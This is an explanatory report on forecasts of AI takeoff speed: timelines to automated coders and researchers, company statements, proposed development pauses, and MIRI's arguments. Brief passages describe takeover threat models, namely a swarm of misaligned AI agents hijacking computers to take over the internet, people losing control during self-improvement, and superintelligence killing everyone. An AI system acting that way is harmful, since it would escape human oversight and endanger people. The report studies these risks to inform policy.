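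This method is reasonable for the AC, because the indicators cover the years leading up to it. It is weak for the gap, because slower progress on coding benchmarks than in the scenario is little evidence of how quickly ideas get harder to find once AI does the research.

By August the forecasters had grown dissatisfied with time horizons because nobody knows what horizon an AC needs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate when an AC will arrive. One extrapolates the speedup AI gives coders. The other extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score described earlier. For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave nearly the same date. The forecasts moved only slightly earlier, but the forecasters were more confident in them.

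In earlier versions, a simulated company benefited from a better algorithm at once. In the August version, the company must first train a new model, a kind of delay that Ord calls generation time, and this lengthened the takeoff. Lifland also made two changes that shortened it. He raised his estimate of how quickly AI gains research taste by about a tenth, after seeing early results from a test of that skill. He also assumed that the best researcher's experiments are worth 4 times as much as the median researcher's, up from 3.7.

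### From METR's report to dates in 2027

METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7x speedup from AI. The previous section's figure of 1.8x assumes that the causes of the doubling add up. If they multiply instead, the speedup from AI is 2^0.8, or about 1.74x.

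The 1.7x applies to overall progress. If we again assume that software accounts for half of that progress, AI is making software improve 2.4 times as fast as it otherwise would. The forecasters estimate that this speedup is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although capabilities were behind the scenario in the summer. If both comparisons are right, AI of a given ability is helping research more than it does in the scenario.

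The forecasters then estimated when an SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour speedup that researchers report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each capability point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
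| Davidson's toy model, if a software intelligence explosion occurs | During 2027 |
| Run the August model and keep only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste differ in whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. For the speedup per capability point, the date is December if staff reports of AI's help are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, which would mean all the growth came in the past twelve months.

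Extrapolating trends in research taste, reported speedups or automation levels leaves out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the work, so the resulting dates could be too late. But staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them. The six methods also rely heavily on evidence from one company over a short period, so their agreement supports 2027 much less strongly than six independent estimates would.

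The last method gives the earliest date because the surviving runs are unusual. In the median one, AI matched the research taste of the company's median researcher by September 2026, compared with May 2030 under Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings. The forecasters also tried keeping only runs in which the speedup had been 1.2x in May 2026. This made the SAR later, because growing from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower than in most runs that reach 1.7x.

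### What shortened the gap in November

METR's evidence is mostly about the period before SAR, and most of the methods in the table stop there. To estimate the time from SAR to TED-AI, the forecasters needed a model of how automation feeds back into research, so they used the August model with its settings unchanged.

Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate brings the SAR forward. It probably also shortens the gap, because runs with powerful early automation tend to have powerful automation later. Much of the change in the gap would then come from inferring later automation from early automation, a link Kokotajlo had questioned a year earlier. Davidson's view that the METR report is only moderate evidence of acceleration after automation is consistent with a more cautious version of that inference.

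The published odds imply a short gap. Suppose one of the forecasters gives the SAR a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance. That forecaster thinks TED-AI has a two-in-three chance of following by the end of the year if an SAR arrives in 2027.

*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a variant of the November model, tests how much this depends on research taste. It divides taste into two skills. One is judging whether a gain in a small experiment will carry over to full scale, which a company can check by running the large version. The other is judging whether a gain on some metric reflects real value, which is much harder to check.

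If both skills improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, as in the original, TED-AI arrives in June 2027, close to the project's own median of July. If the second skill improves by only 0.5, TED-AI arrives 20 months later, in February 2029. The slower rate is an assumption, but METR's finding that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement makes it plausible. A forecaster could accept everything METR reported and still expect the later date.

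### Why were the August forecasts wrong?

Less than three months before the November update, even Kokotajlo's model-based forecast, the most aggressive one, put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x in November at under 4%. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation in both the model's settings and its structure. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns coding by systems close to an AC. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

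Kokotajlo's August inputs explain a good part of the miss. They were a coding speedup of 2x, with the part above 1 doubling every five months. With those inputs, coding would have been about 2.5 times as fast by November. Even if all research work had sped up that much, the previous section's simple model would give an overall speedup of only 1.3x. An overall speedup of 1.7x would require researchers to work nearly six times as fast.

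In an April survey, Anthropic staff had estimated the speedup at 4x on average. Kokotajlo discounted this, partly because an earlier METR trial had found a far smaller effect and he suspected that employees overestimate AI's help. If METR's new estimate is right, the survey was more accurate than his 2x. In that case, much of the error was in the estimate of how far automation had already gone, and correcting it would bring the SAR forward but provide no evidence about b.

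Tadepalli doubts that AI helps that much. In Redwood Research's model, a speedup of about 1.6x requires researchers to be seven times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that if they were, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up its best AI. When OpenAI gave its own researchers a similar choice, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its compute to keep using frontier models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that those answers imply AI makes researchers 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

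The OpenAI question understates AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful research assistant. Tadepalli also expects the true speedup to be somewhat above 1.12x. But if the speedup is nearer 1.3x than 1.7x, the August model needs little correction.

Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the November revision but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028. He also argues that forecasters should have moved months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress in similar terms.

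### How much would a waiting period lengthen the takeoff?

The forecasts so far assume that nobody deliberately slows down. On November 30, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of such a rule from January 2027, assuming generously that it covered every small improvement to a model. The SAR would arrive about 2 months later and TED-AI about 3.5 to 5 months later, so the gap between them would grow by 1.5 to 3 months. These are medians of wide distributions.

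Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping it up throughout the takeoff would delay the SAR by about 2 weeks and TED-AI by about 4 weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's latest takeoff model to extend the calculation to superintelligence (ASI) and found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

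The SAR is delayed by roughly the length of the wait. TED-AI and ASI are delayed by more, because each postponed model also postpones the improvements it would have helped to make. All these delays stay within months because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In Lifland's modelling, Anthropic's decision to put off its next large training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, since the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

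## What gaps do Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements imply?

Anthropic has given dates for powerful AI, and OpenAI has given one for an automated AI researcher. Neither has stated a takeoff speed to go with them, so readers have to infer one from the milestones the companies name and from what their leaders propose to do about the pace of progress.

### Anthropic's dates for powerful AI

Amodei introduced the term "powerful AI" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to Redwood Research, the essay gave 2026 as the earliest likely date but allowed that powerful AI could take much longer. Amodei also wrote that, with powerful AI, the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology might take 5 to 10. That is a tenfold speedup in a field that depends on slow experiments with living things, so it is weak evidence of how quickly AI would advance to superintelligence (ASI).

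Anthropic's March 2025 recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's blog post about them said more firmly that the company expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and credited this view to Amodei's more cautious essay. The recommendations also stated flatly that someone would build powerful AI during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Redwood Research takes that to mean a probability of perhaps 80% by then. For early 2027, the different wordings could mean anything from a 25% chance to better than even. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view.

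None of these statements gives a date for an earlier milestone. The closest is a forecast Amodei made around the same time that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. Those twelve months end in March 2026, roughly 7 to 13 months before the late 2026 or early 2027 date for powerful AI. But AI could write all the code well before an automated coder (AC) exists, because engineers might still decide what to build and fix what goes wrong. In the autumn of 2025, Claude probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, yet they reported working only 20% to 40% faster. Part of those 7 to 13 months could therefore fall before takeoff.

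By January 2026 Amodei was giving a wider range for powerful AI. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. He also wrote that the point where one generation of AI builds the next by itself may be one to two years away. If both happen within that one-to-two-year window, they are at most a year apart. This is closer to a stated gap than anything in the 2025 documents, though "could" and "may" allow for a longer one.

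*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports that Amodei thought AI was progressing at about the expected pace, give or take a year or two, except that coding was ahead. If coding comes early and everything else comes on time, the gap between an AC and powerful AI gets longer.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) warned that AI might be able to design, train and improve its successors within two years, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). That period ends in June 2028, five months after the end of Amodei's January range.

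Amodei's essays since then have dealt more with the pace of progress than with the arrival of powerful AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Such a swarm could be far less capable than powerful AI, so this warning doesn't imply a date for powerful AI. He also expects that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, so he evidently allows years for AI's abilities to produce results in medicine.

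On November 30, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thought AI could not do this yet but might be able to soon.

### Most of takeoff is over when powerful AI arrives

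Anthropic's "powerful AI" comes late in takeoff. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt places it halfway between a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and an AI that can do any remote job, which makes it close to a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). *AI 2027* reaches that halfway point in September 2027, six months after the superhuman coder (SC) and three months before ASI, so two thirds of the scenario's takeoff is over by then. Adding the whole takeoff to Anthropic's date for powerful AI would count those six months twice.

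Anthropic's date also implies a deadline for the start of takeoff. Greenblatt reads "early 2027" as the first four months of the year. If powerful AI comes six months after an SC, as in *AI 2027*, a company would have needed an SC by the end of October 2026. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which covers that month, found that AI still couldn't contribute much on its own to the core of model training. Unless a company has an SC that it hasn't disclosed, Anthropic's date can now be right only if takeoff is even faster than in *AI 2027*.

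### Greenblatt's path to March 2027

In late 2025 Greenblatt tried to work out what would have to happen for Anthropic to be right, and constructed a path that ends with powerful AI at the start of March 2027. Greenblatt knew of no prediction by the company for the intervening period except the forecast about code, so the steps are Greenblatt's guesses at what Anthropic might expect.

The path is a compressed version of *AI 2027*. Greenblatt judged that AI in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario, roughly at its June 2025 level. The scenario takes 27 months to get from that level to powerful AI in September 2027, while Anthropic's date left about 17. Greenblatt therefore shortened each stage to around 60% of its length, which cut the gap between an SC and powerful AI from six months to 3.5.

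| Date | What AI can do | Speedup of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Starting point | 1.3x |
| March 2026 | Usually complete engineering tasks that take a person a day | 1.8x |
| June 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take two weeks | Nearly 3x |
| September 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take many months | About 5x |
| December 2026 | Do all research engineering | |
| February 2027 | Do all AI research | |
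| March 2027 | Meet the definition of powerful AI | |

On this path, engineering is automated only about two months before research, and powerful AI follows a month later. In February AI is still weaker in other fields than in AI research, but it catches up quickly because AI researchers find ways for it to learn a new field from much less data, and speed up data collection.

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because it would require progress far faster than existing trends. Extending METR's time-horizon trend to the end of 2026 gave AI that could complete tidy 16-hour benchmark tasks half the time. Greenblatt also doubted that partial automation would speed up progress enough, because making engineers ten times as fast might make overall AI progress only about 70% faster. Finally, AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals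 to beating the best ones, and automating all of engineering requires beating the best.

Greenblatt separately questioned whether powerful AI would follow automated engineering so soon. Even if AI did all the engineering by the end of 2026, Greenblatt thought powerful AI was less likely than not to arrive by early 2027, and might come one to four years after the engineering was automated. The gap can be a few months only if automated engineering leads quickly to automated research, and automated research leads quickly to AI that can do nearly anything. A delay in either step is enough to make it much longer. Someone could therefore accept Anthropic's view of when coding will be automated and still expect powerful AI in 2030.

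### How the prediction looks in December 2026

AI now seems to be helping researchers much more than Greenblatt expected. Greenblatt forecast that engineers would be about 1.75 times as fast at the end of 2026. Cotra's very uncertain estimate for Anthropic's researchers, based on METR's assessment, is about ten times, which is higher than even the path's figure for September.

AI's ability to work alone seems to lag behind the path, in which AI can usually complete engineering tasks that take many months by September. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running trained models).

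These figures come from a different company, but they don't conflict with a large speedup. An agent that fails half its tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time if the researcher notices and corrects the failures. For takeoff, the failures matter more than the time saved, because an SAR has to work without a researcher correcting it.

Greenblatt had also said that the 6% would rise to perhaps 15% if, by June 2026, AI made engineers about three times as fast and usually completed tasks lasting several weeks. Greenblatt's median for the full automation of AI research would then be around mid-2029, and the median for powerful AI would be the start of 2031. Those medians are a year and a half apart, compared with one month on the path constructed for Anthropic. The year's evidence meets the speed condition better than the long-task condition, so neither 6% nor 15% should be read as Greenblatt's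 present estimate.

Anthropic's prediction has not yet failed. By Greenblatt's standard, it will have clearly failed if AI at the start of July 2027 obviously can't automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs. The "late 2026" part of the predicted window is nearly over, though. Powerful AI should be able to build its successor almost on its own, but Amodei wrote on November 30 that AI could not yet do this.

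### OpenAI's dates for an automated researcher

OpenAI's main dates come from a livestream in October 2025. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as calling it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Redwood Research, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called these internal goals and warned that the dates might be quite wrong. Companies can set goals they will probably miss, so the dates aren't necessarily median forecasts.

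OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) announced that the company had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company also reported strong progress towards the goal for March 2028.

OpenAI's two dated milestones are 18 months apart. Much of that period probably falls before takeoff, because an intern that needs people to define its tasks is well short of an AC. OpenAI hasn't said when between the two dates it expects AI to be able to replace its coding staff. If that happened in mid-2027, for example, the gap from AC to automated researcher would be about nine months.

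OpenAI describes the automated researcher as a system "that can work under human supervision", which doesn't settle whether it would be an SAR. If it needs supervision, an SAR would come later than March 2028. If OpenAI merely chooses to supervise it, the goal amounts to an SAR by March 2028, slightly later than the AI Futures Project now thinks likely. People at OpenAI currently set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

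Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers work. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would have four times as much research labour as its staff alone provide. In the simple model used earlier for Anthropic, that would speed up overall progress by less than 50%. OpenAI likewise cautions that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as its measures of agents' work.

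### How do OpenAI's leaders date superintelligence?

In September 2024 Altman wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, though it could take longer. Two to three thousand days from then would be March 2030 to December 2032. If an automated researcher arrives in March 2028, superintelligence would follow two to nearly five years later. That is a slower takeoff than *AI 2027*'s, but the inference is weak because Altman gave the two dates 13 months apart and didn't present either as a median. If "a few" meant four thousand days, the date would be September 2035.

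In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that takeoff had already started. He expected 2026 to bring AI that could produce novel insights and 2027 to bring robots that could do real-world tasks. His "takeoff" therefore begins before AI automates coding, so its length can't be compared with the gap from AC to ASI.

In the essay, Altman also imagined AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even in a month, which would be speedups of 10x and 120x. In *AI 2027*, research reaches a 10x speedup between the SC and the SAR, and 120x between the SAR and the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), so Altman was contemplating research as fast as in the scenario's later stages. "Gentle" describes how people would experience the change more than how fast AI would improve.

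Altman's 2026 statements give less basis for calculating a gap. In a July interview, translated by 茄子 (2026) in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, he said he thought humanity had already entered the singularity, which he described as a continuing exponential curve with no single tipping point. In December he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders (2026) in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Because he described the singularity as under way in July but still ahead in December, the term can't serve as a milestone.

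In 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the December conversation, Altman thought people in 2000 could have predicted 2020 quite accurately, and people in 2020 could roughly have predicted 2025, but he could not say with any confidence what would happen in 2029. That year begins nine months after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. He may find 2029 hard to predict because he expects a fast takeoff to start in 2028, or because he doesn't know whether takeoff will have started by then.

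Pachocki has been somewhat more definite about self-improvement. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls concluding in 2023 that machines would become meaningfully smarter than people within his lifetime. Mowshowitz (2026), in a reply with the same title, summarises him as now expecting recursive self-improvement in a few years, based on OpenAI's internal results. "A few years" from September 2026 probably means 2028 or later, so self-improvement would begin around the time the automated researcher arrives, or after it. How long it would then take to reach ASI remains open.

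### What do the proposed pauses reveal?

A plan for slowing AI down can indicate how fast its author expects AI to improve. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in AI research. A delay of a few months would hardly matter in a ten-year takeoff, but four more months would lengthen the nine-month takeoff in *AI 2027* by almost half. The proposal makes most sense if Amodei expects important new models every few months and a takeoff short enough for such delays to matter.

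That is consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, but it is limited evidence about the gap. Someone unsure about takeoff speed might propose the same rule as a precaution, or choose a short wait because competitors would be more likely to accept it.

The wait would also gain much less time than Amodei wants. In September he argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 126 days, about a sixth to a third of the time Amodei wants. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining one to two years would take a wait of about six months to a year. Amodei would let a government agency extend the initial period substantially, so the proposal could in principle gain that much time. Lifland thinks even two years would be too little, and that making the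 risk very small would require many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

The delay implied by Anthropic's 14-day experiment depends heavily on what researchers do while they wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from the point where people lose control. If all progress stopped during each wait, the delay would be 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström considers that hopelessly inadequate, and objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too. Gould and Bostock calculate a delay of only 37 days, because in their model research continues during the wait.

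The six-week delay to Anthropic's next large training run is even weaker evidence about takeoff. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". He was comparing it with the lead of one American company over another, which is rarely more than a few months, and with America's lead over China, which is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The AI Futures Project instead estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, and its answer was 2 to 3 days. A company could release its next model six weeks late even though its researchers lost almost no time in improving AI.

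The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and Amodei didn't tie it to a forecast of takeoff. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the chips for later stages of training. If so, the delay would set Anthropic back even less.

OpenAI proposes a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for it in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. Companies would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, according to Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows and as people's own abilities improve, Altman said in a statement quoted by Landymore (2026),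 in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

A waiting period lengthens every step of takeoff, whereas a ceiling would stop progress at some level until someone raised it. A ceiling below ASI would make the gap last as long as the ceiling did, however fast AI could otherwise improve. But OpenAI proposes to limit superintelligence itself, which suggests it would let AI become superintelligent and then restrict how far it surpassed people. The statement mentions perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way to track progress. Downes thinks the proposal amounts to no limits. Altman nevertheless said on the December podcast that he was not very confident that full self-improvement would go well for people, and he said its speed and extent would need limits.

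Many of the companies' employees are openly uncertain about the gap. In July 2026, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. It notes that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this will accelerate progress. The signatories see a real risk of rapid acceleration but don't forecast it.

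### Stated dates and inferred gaps

Only the 18-month gap in the last row comes directly from a company's own target dates. The other gaps depend on combining separate statements or on Greenblatt's reconstruction.

| Statement | Milestone and date | Wording | Inferred gap | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes essentially all code by March 2026 | "May" | 7 to 13 months to powerful AI | When AI could replace the engineers |
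| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | "Expect" in the blog post, "could" in the submission | 3.5 months from automated engineering, on Greenblatt's path | How long from powerful AI to ASI |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI, and AI that builds its successor, each in one to two years | "Could" and "may", with powerful AI possibly much later | At most a year between them, if both arrive in that range | Which comes first, and how long until ASI |
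| Amodei, November 2026 | Full recursive self-improvement in the near future | "May" | Short enough for a wait of 60 to 90 days to matter | A date, and what follows it |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence in a few thousand days, or about 2030 to 2032 | "Possible" | Two to nearly five years after OpenAI's automated researcher | How far beyond people it would be |
| Altman, December 2026 | "On the eve of the singularity" | Confident, but undated | None | What would count as the singularity |
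| OpenAI, October 2025 and September 2026 | Research intern by September 2026 (achieved), automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Internal goals that "may be quite wrong" | 18 months between them | Whether the researcher would need people, and how long until ASI |

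## What does MIRI assume about takeoff, and why does it give no dates?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants governments to agree to halt the development of superintelligence. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, it gives no date for any milestone. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has long expected a fast takeoff, but he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that superintelligence would kill everyone even if it arrived slowly. In their argument, takeoff speed mainly affects how much warning people would get.

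### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design a still smarter one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how large the returns would be, that is, how much intelligence each round of self-improvement would add for the next.

He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons produced by each old one is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its activity doubled every two minutes.

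It grew that slowly only because some neutrons emerge late, from the decay of other fission products. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, activity would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a takeoff likewise depends on how much each round of improvement returns and how long it takes. Yudkowsky expects rounds to be short, because an AI could rewrite its own code or rent more computers without waiting for new chip factories.

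He described three possible outcomes. If each step up in ability takes exponentially more thinking, self-improvement stalls, and millions of AI copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one would. If AI behaves like the world economy, which has reinvested its gains and grown roughly exponentially for many decades, growth gradually speeds up everywhere. If self-improvement brings much higher returns than that, a single AI can pull far ahead of everyone else.

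Yudkowsky argued for the third outcome, but he wrote that going from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence might take months or years, or days or seconds. He also guessed that the process would start in an AI well below the level of a von Neumann who thinks very fast and works on many things at once. That level is close to that of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), so he expected self-improvement to take off before an SAR existed.

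### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is that evolution kept improving the brains of human ancestors without needing ten times as long for each successive improvement. If improvements had become much harder to find, he argues, other species should have nearly caught up before our ancestors reached the next one. Chimpanzees might then have had a simple language by the time people had grammar.

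One objection is that our ancestors' brains may have improved so much because natural selection on them was much stronger than on other animals' brains. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably intensified, but he thinks genetics limits how far the returns to selection can have fallen. In a population of N, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations.

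A mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through a population of 500,000, and takes 875 generations to do so. With a tenth of that advantage, it has a 0.6% chance and takes 8,750 generations. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate people from chimpanzees, so if returns had kept shrinking, brains would hardly have improved.

This is reasonable evidence that minds don't become drastically harder to improve near the human level. It is weaker evidence about takeoff, because evolution involved an enormous number of trials. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that 10^30 to 10^40 organisms lived before humans evolved. An AI researcher has to test ideas on a limited number of chips, and we can't tell from the evolutionary record whether that would be enough.

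Language models have also taken a different route from evolution. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he would be astonished if engineers needed 80 years to build an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, since the two brains have so much in common. If that happened, he would conclude that the engineers had matched *Homo erectus*'s performance without building anything like it. Today's models, which excel at mathematics but still need people to direct their research, fit that description fairly well. The speed at which *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus* may therefore be a poor guide to how far these models still have to go.

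### Thresholds and unused computing power

Small improvements can have sudden effects if they carry a system across a threshold. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare human brains with chimpanzee brains, which are similar but three or four times smaller. Humans have no extra brain part for engineering, yet only humans have been to the moon. By an unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size, AI models grew roughly a thousandfold in four years, so a fourfold increase doesn't take long.

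Yudkowsky and Soares don't know where the thresholds for AI are. The missing piece might be long-term memory, or the ability to build better AI, or something nobody is looking for. They think another fourfold increase in size might be enough, or that a new design and a decade of research might be needed first.

A threshold matters more if there is an "overhang", meaning computing power that a better algorithm could use immediately. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run about 20 million AI researchers. That would be an overhang, because the company could move those chips from serving customers to research as soon as an SAR existed.

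Yudkowsky expects an AI to use up quick gains from better software before it waits for new chips. He compares an investment that pays back a hundredfold after a year with one that grows by 0.1% every hour. The second grows more than 6,000-fold in a year if the gains are reinvested. The comparison explains why an AI would try software first, but not how much software can improve on fixed chips, which the estimates of the returns to research effort (r) are meant to measure.

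### Would the case for a halt survive a slow takeoff?

High returns, thresholds and overhangs all make a fast takeoff more likely, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't need any of them to argue that superintelligence would be fatal. They assume that AI will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, at whatever speed, and that its makers will fail to give it goals compatible with human survival. Yudkowsky had already written in 2013 that even a very fast takeoff could be good or bad, depending on the AI's goals.

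Speed could still affect whether the makers fail, because in a slow takeoff researchers would have years to study systems nearly as capable as the dangerous ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that people who expect a slower takeoff should worry less about getting every technical detail right in advance and more about being able to steer governments and companies.

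The case for a halt therefore holds even if takeoff is slow, provided that ten or twenty extra years of such work would still not be enough. Someone who thinks those years would probably be enough has much less reason to support a halt. This disagreement is about how hard AI is to control, so evidence about takeoff speed can't settle it.

The case for halting *now* depends more on speed. If takeoff were certain to last a decade, governments could wait to act until its first stages had persuaded the public. Yudkowsky and Soares think a fast takeoff is likely enough to make waiting reckless. An overhang would also complicate a halt. If factories kept making chips while AI research stopped, whoever resumed the research would have far more computing power, and takeoff could be faster.

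### Why is there no year?

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they give the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939. He was right, but he could not have predicted that the first one would be ready to test in six years.

Fermi could make a more exact prediction because he understood how neutrons behave. He calculated that his reactor would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Without that theory, he could still have expected the reaction to start eventually, but he couldn't have said at which layer. Nobody understands intelligence well enough to make a similar calculation for AI.

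Yudkowsky made the same point in 2013 with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates that after n failures and no successes, the next attempt has a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. Suppose eight AI systems have each surpassed all earlier ones, and none has started an intelligence explosion. The ninth then has a 10% chance of starting one, but there is a 50% chance that at least one of the next nine will. The rule crudely treats all attempts as equally promising, but it shows how someone can expect an event without expecting it at any particular time.

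Yudkowsky and Soares are also cautious because other forecasters' dates have shifted. In 2021, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049. In 2022 it expected it in 2037, and in 2023 it expected it in 2033. But both revisions moved the date earlier, which is as much a reason to give an earlier date as to give none. Forecasters can also express their uncertainty as a wide range, as the AI Futures Project does. Anyone who says the world must act soon implicitly gives near dates a substantial probability, and stating that probability would let others check it.

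If the thresholds are unknown, an early milestone such as an automated coder (AC) gives poor warning, because it could arrive years before the decisive threshold or just after it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject waiting until AI is slightly better than people at every mental task. They compare it to watching early humans make fire and asking to be woken when they are halfway to the moon, since humans covered the second half of that journey in two days. On this view, one can't date superintelligence (ASI) by adding a fixed gap to the date for an AC. An AC would still be a reason for alarm, because AI that can build better AI is one of the possible thresholds, but not having one yet wouldn't mean there was time left.

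### Hanson's case for a shared takeoff

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called "foom". Hanson expected AI to speed up growth across the whole economy instead. Yudkowsky later described what Hanson's kind of takeoff would look like. Many AI projects would trade improvements, because each would earn more by selling a discovery than by keeping it secret. Projects that fell behind would catch up easily by copying, much as China's economy grew by about 8% a year while Australia's grew by 3%. No single AI would contribute more than a small part of the total progress.

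A shared takeoff could still be fast. Hanson has predicted that the world economy could start to double in somewhere between a month and a year. If it doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project would get far ahead of the others.

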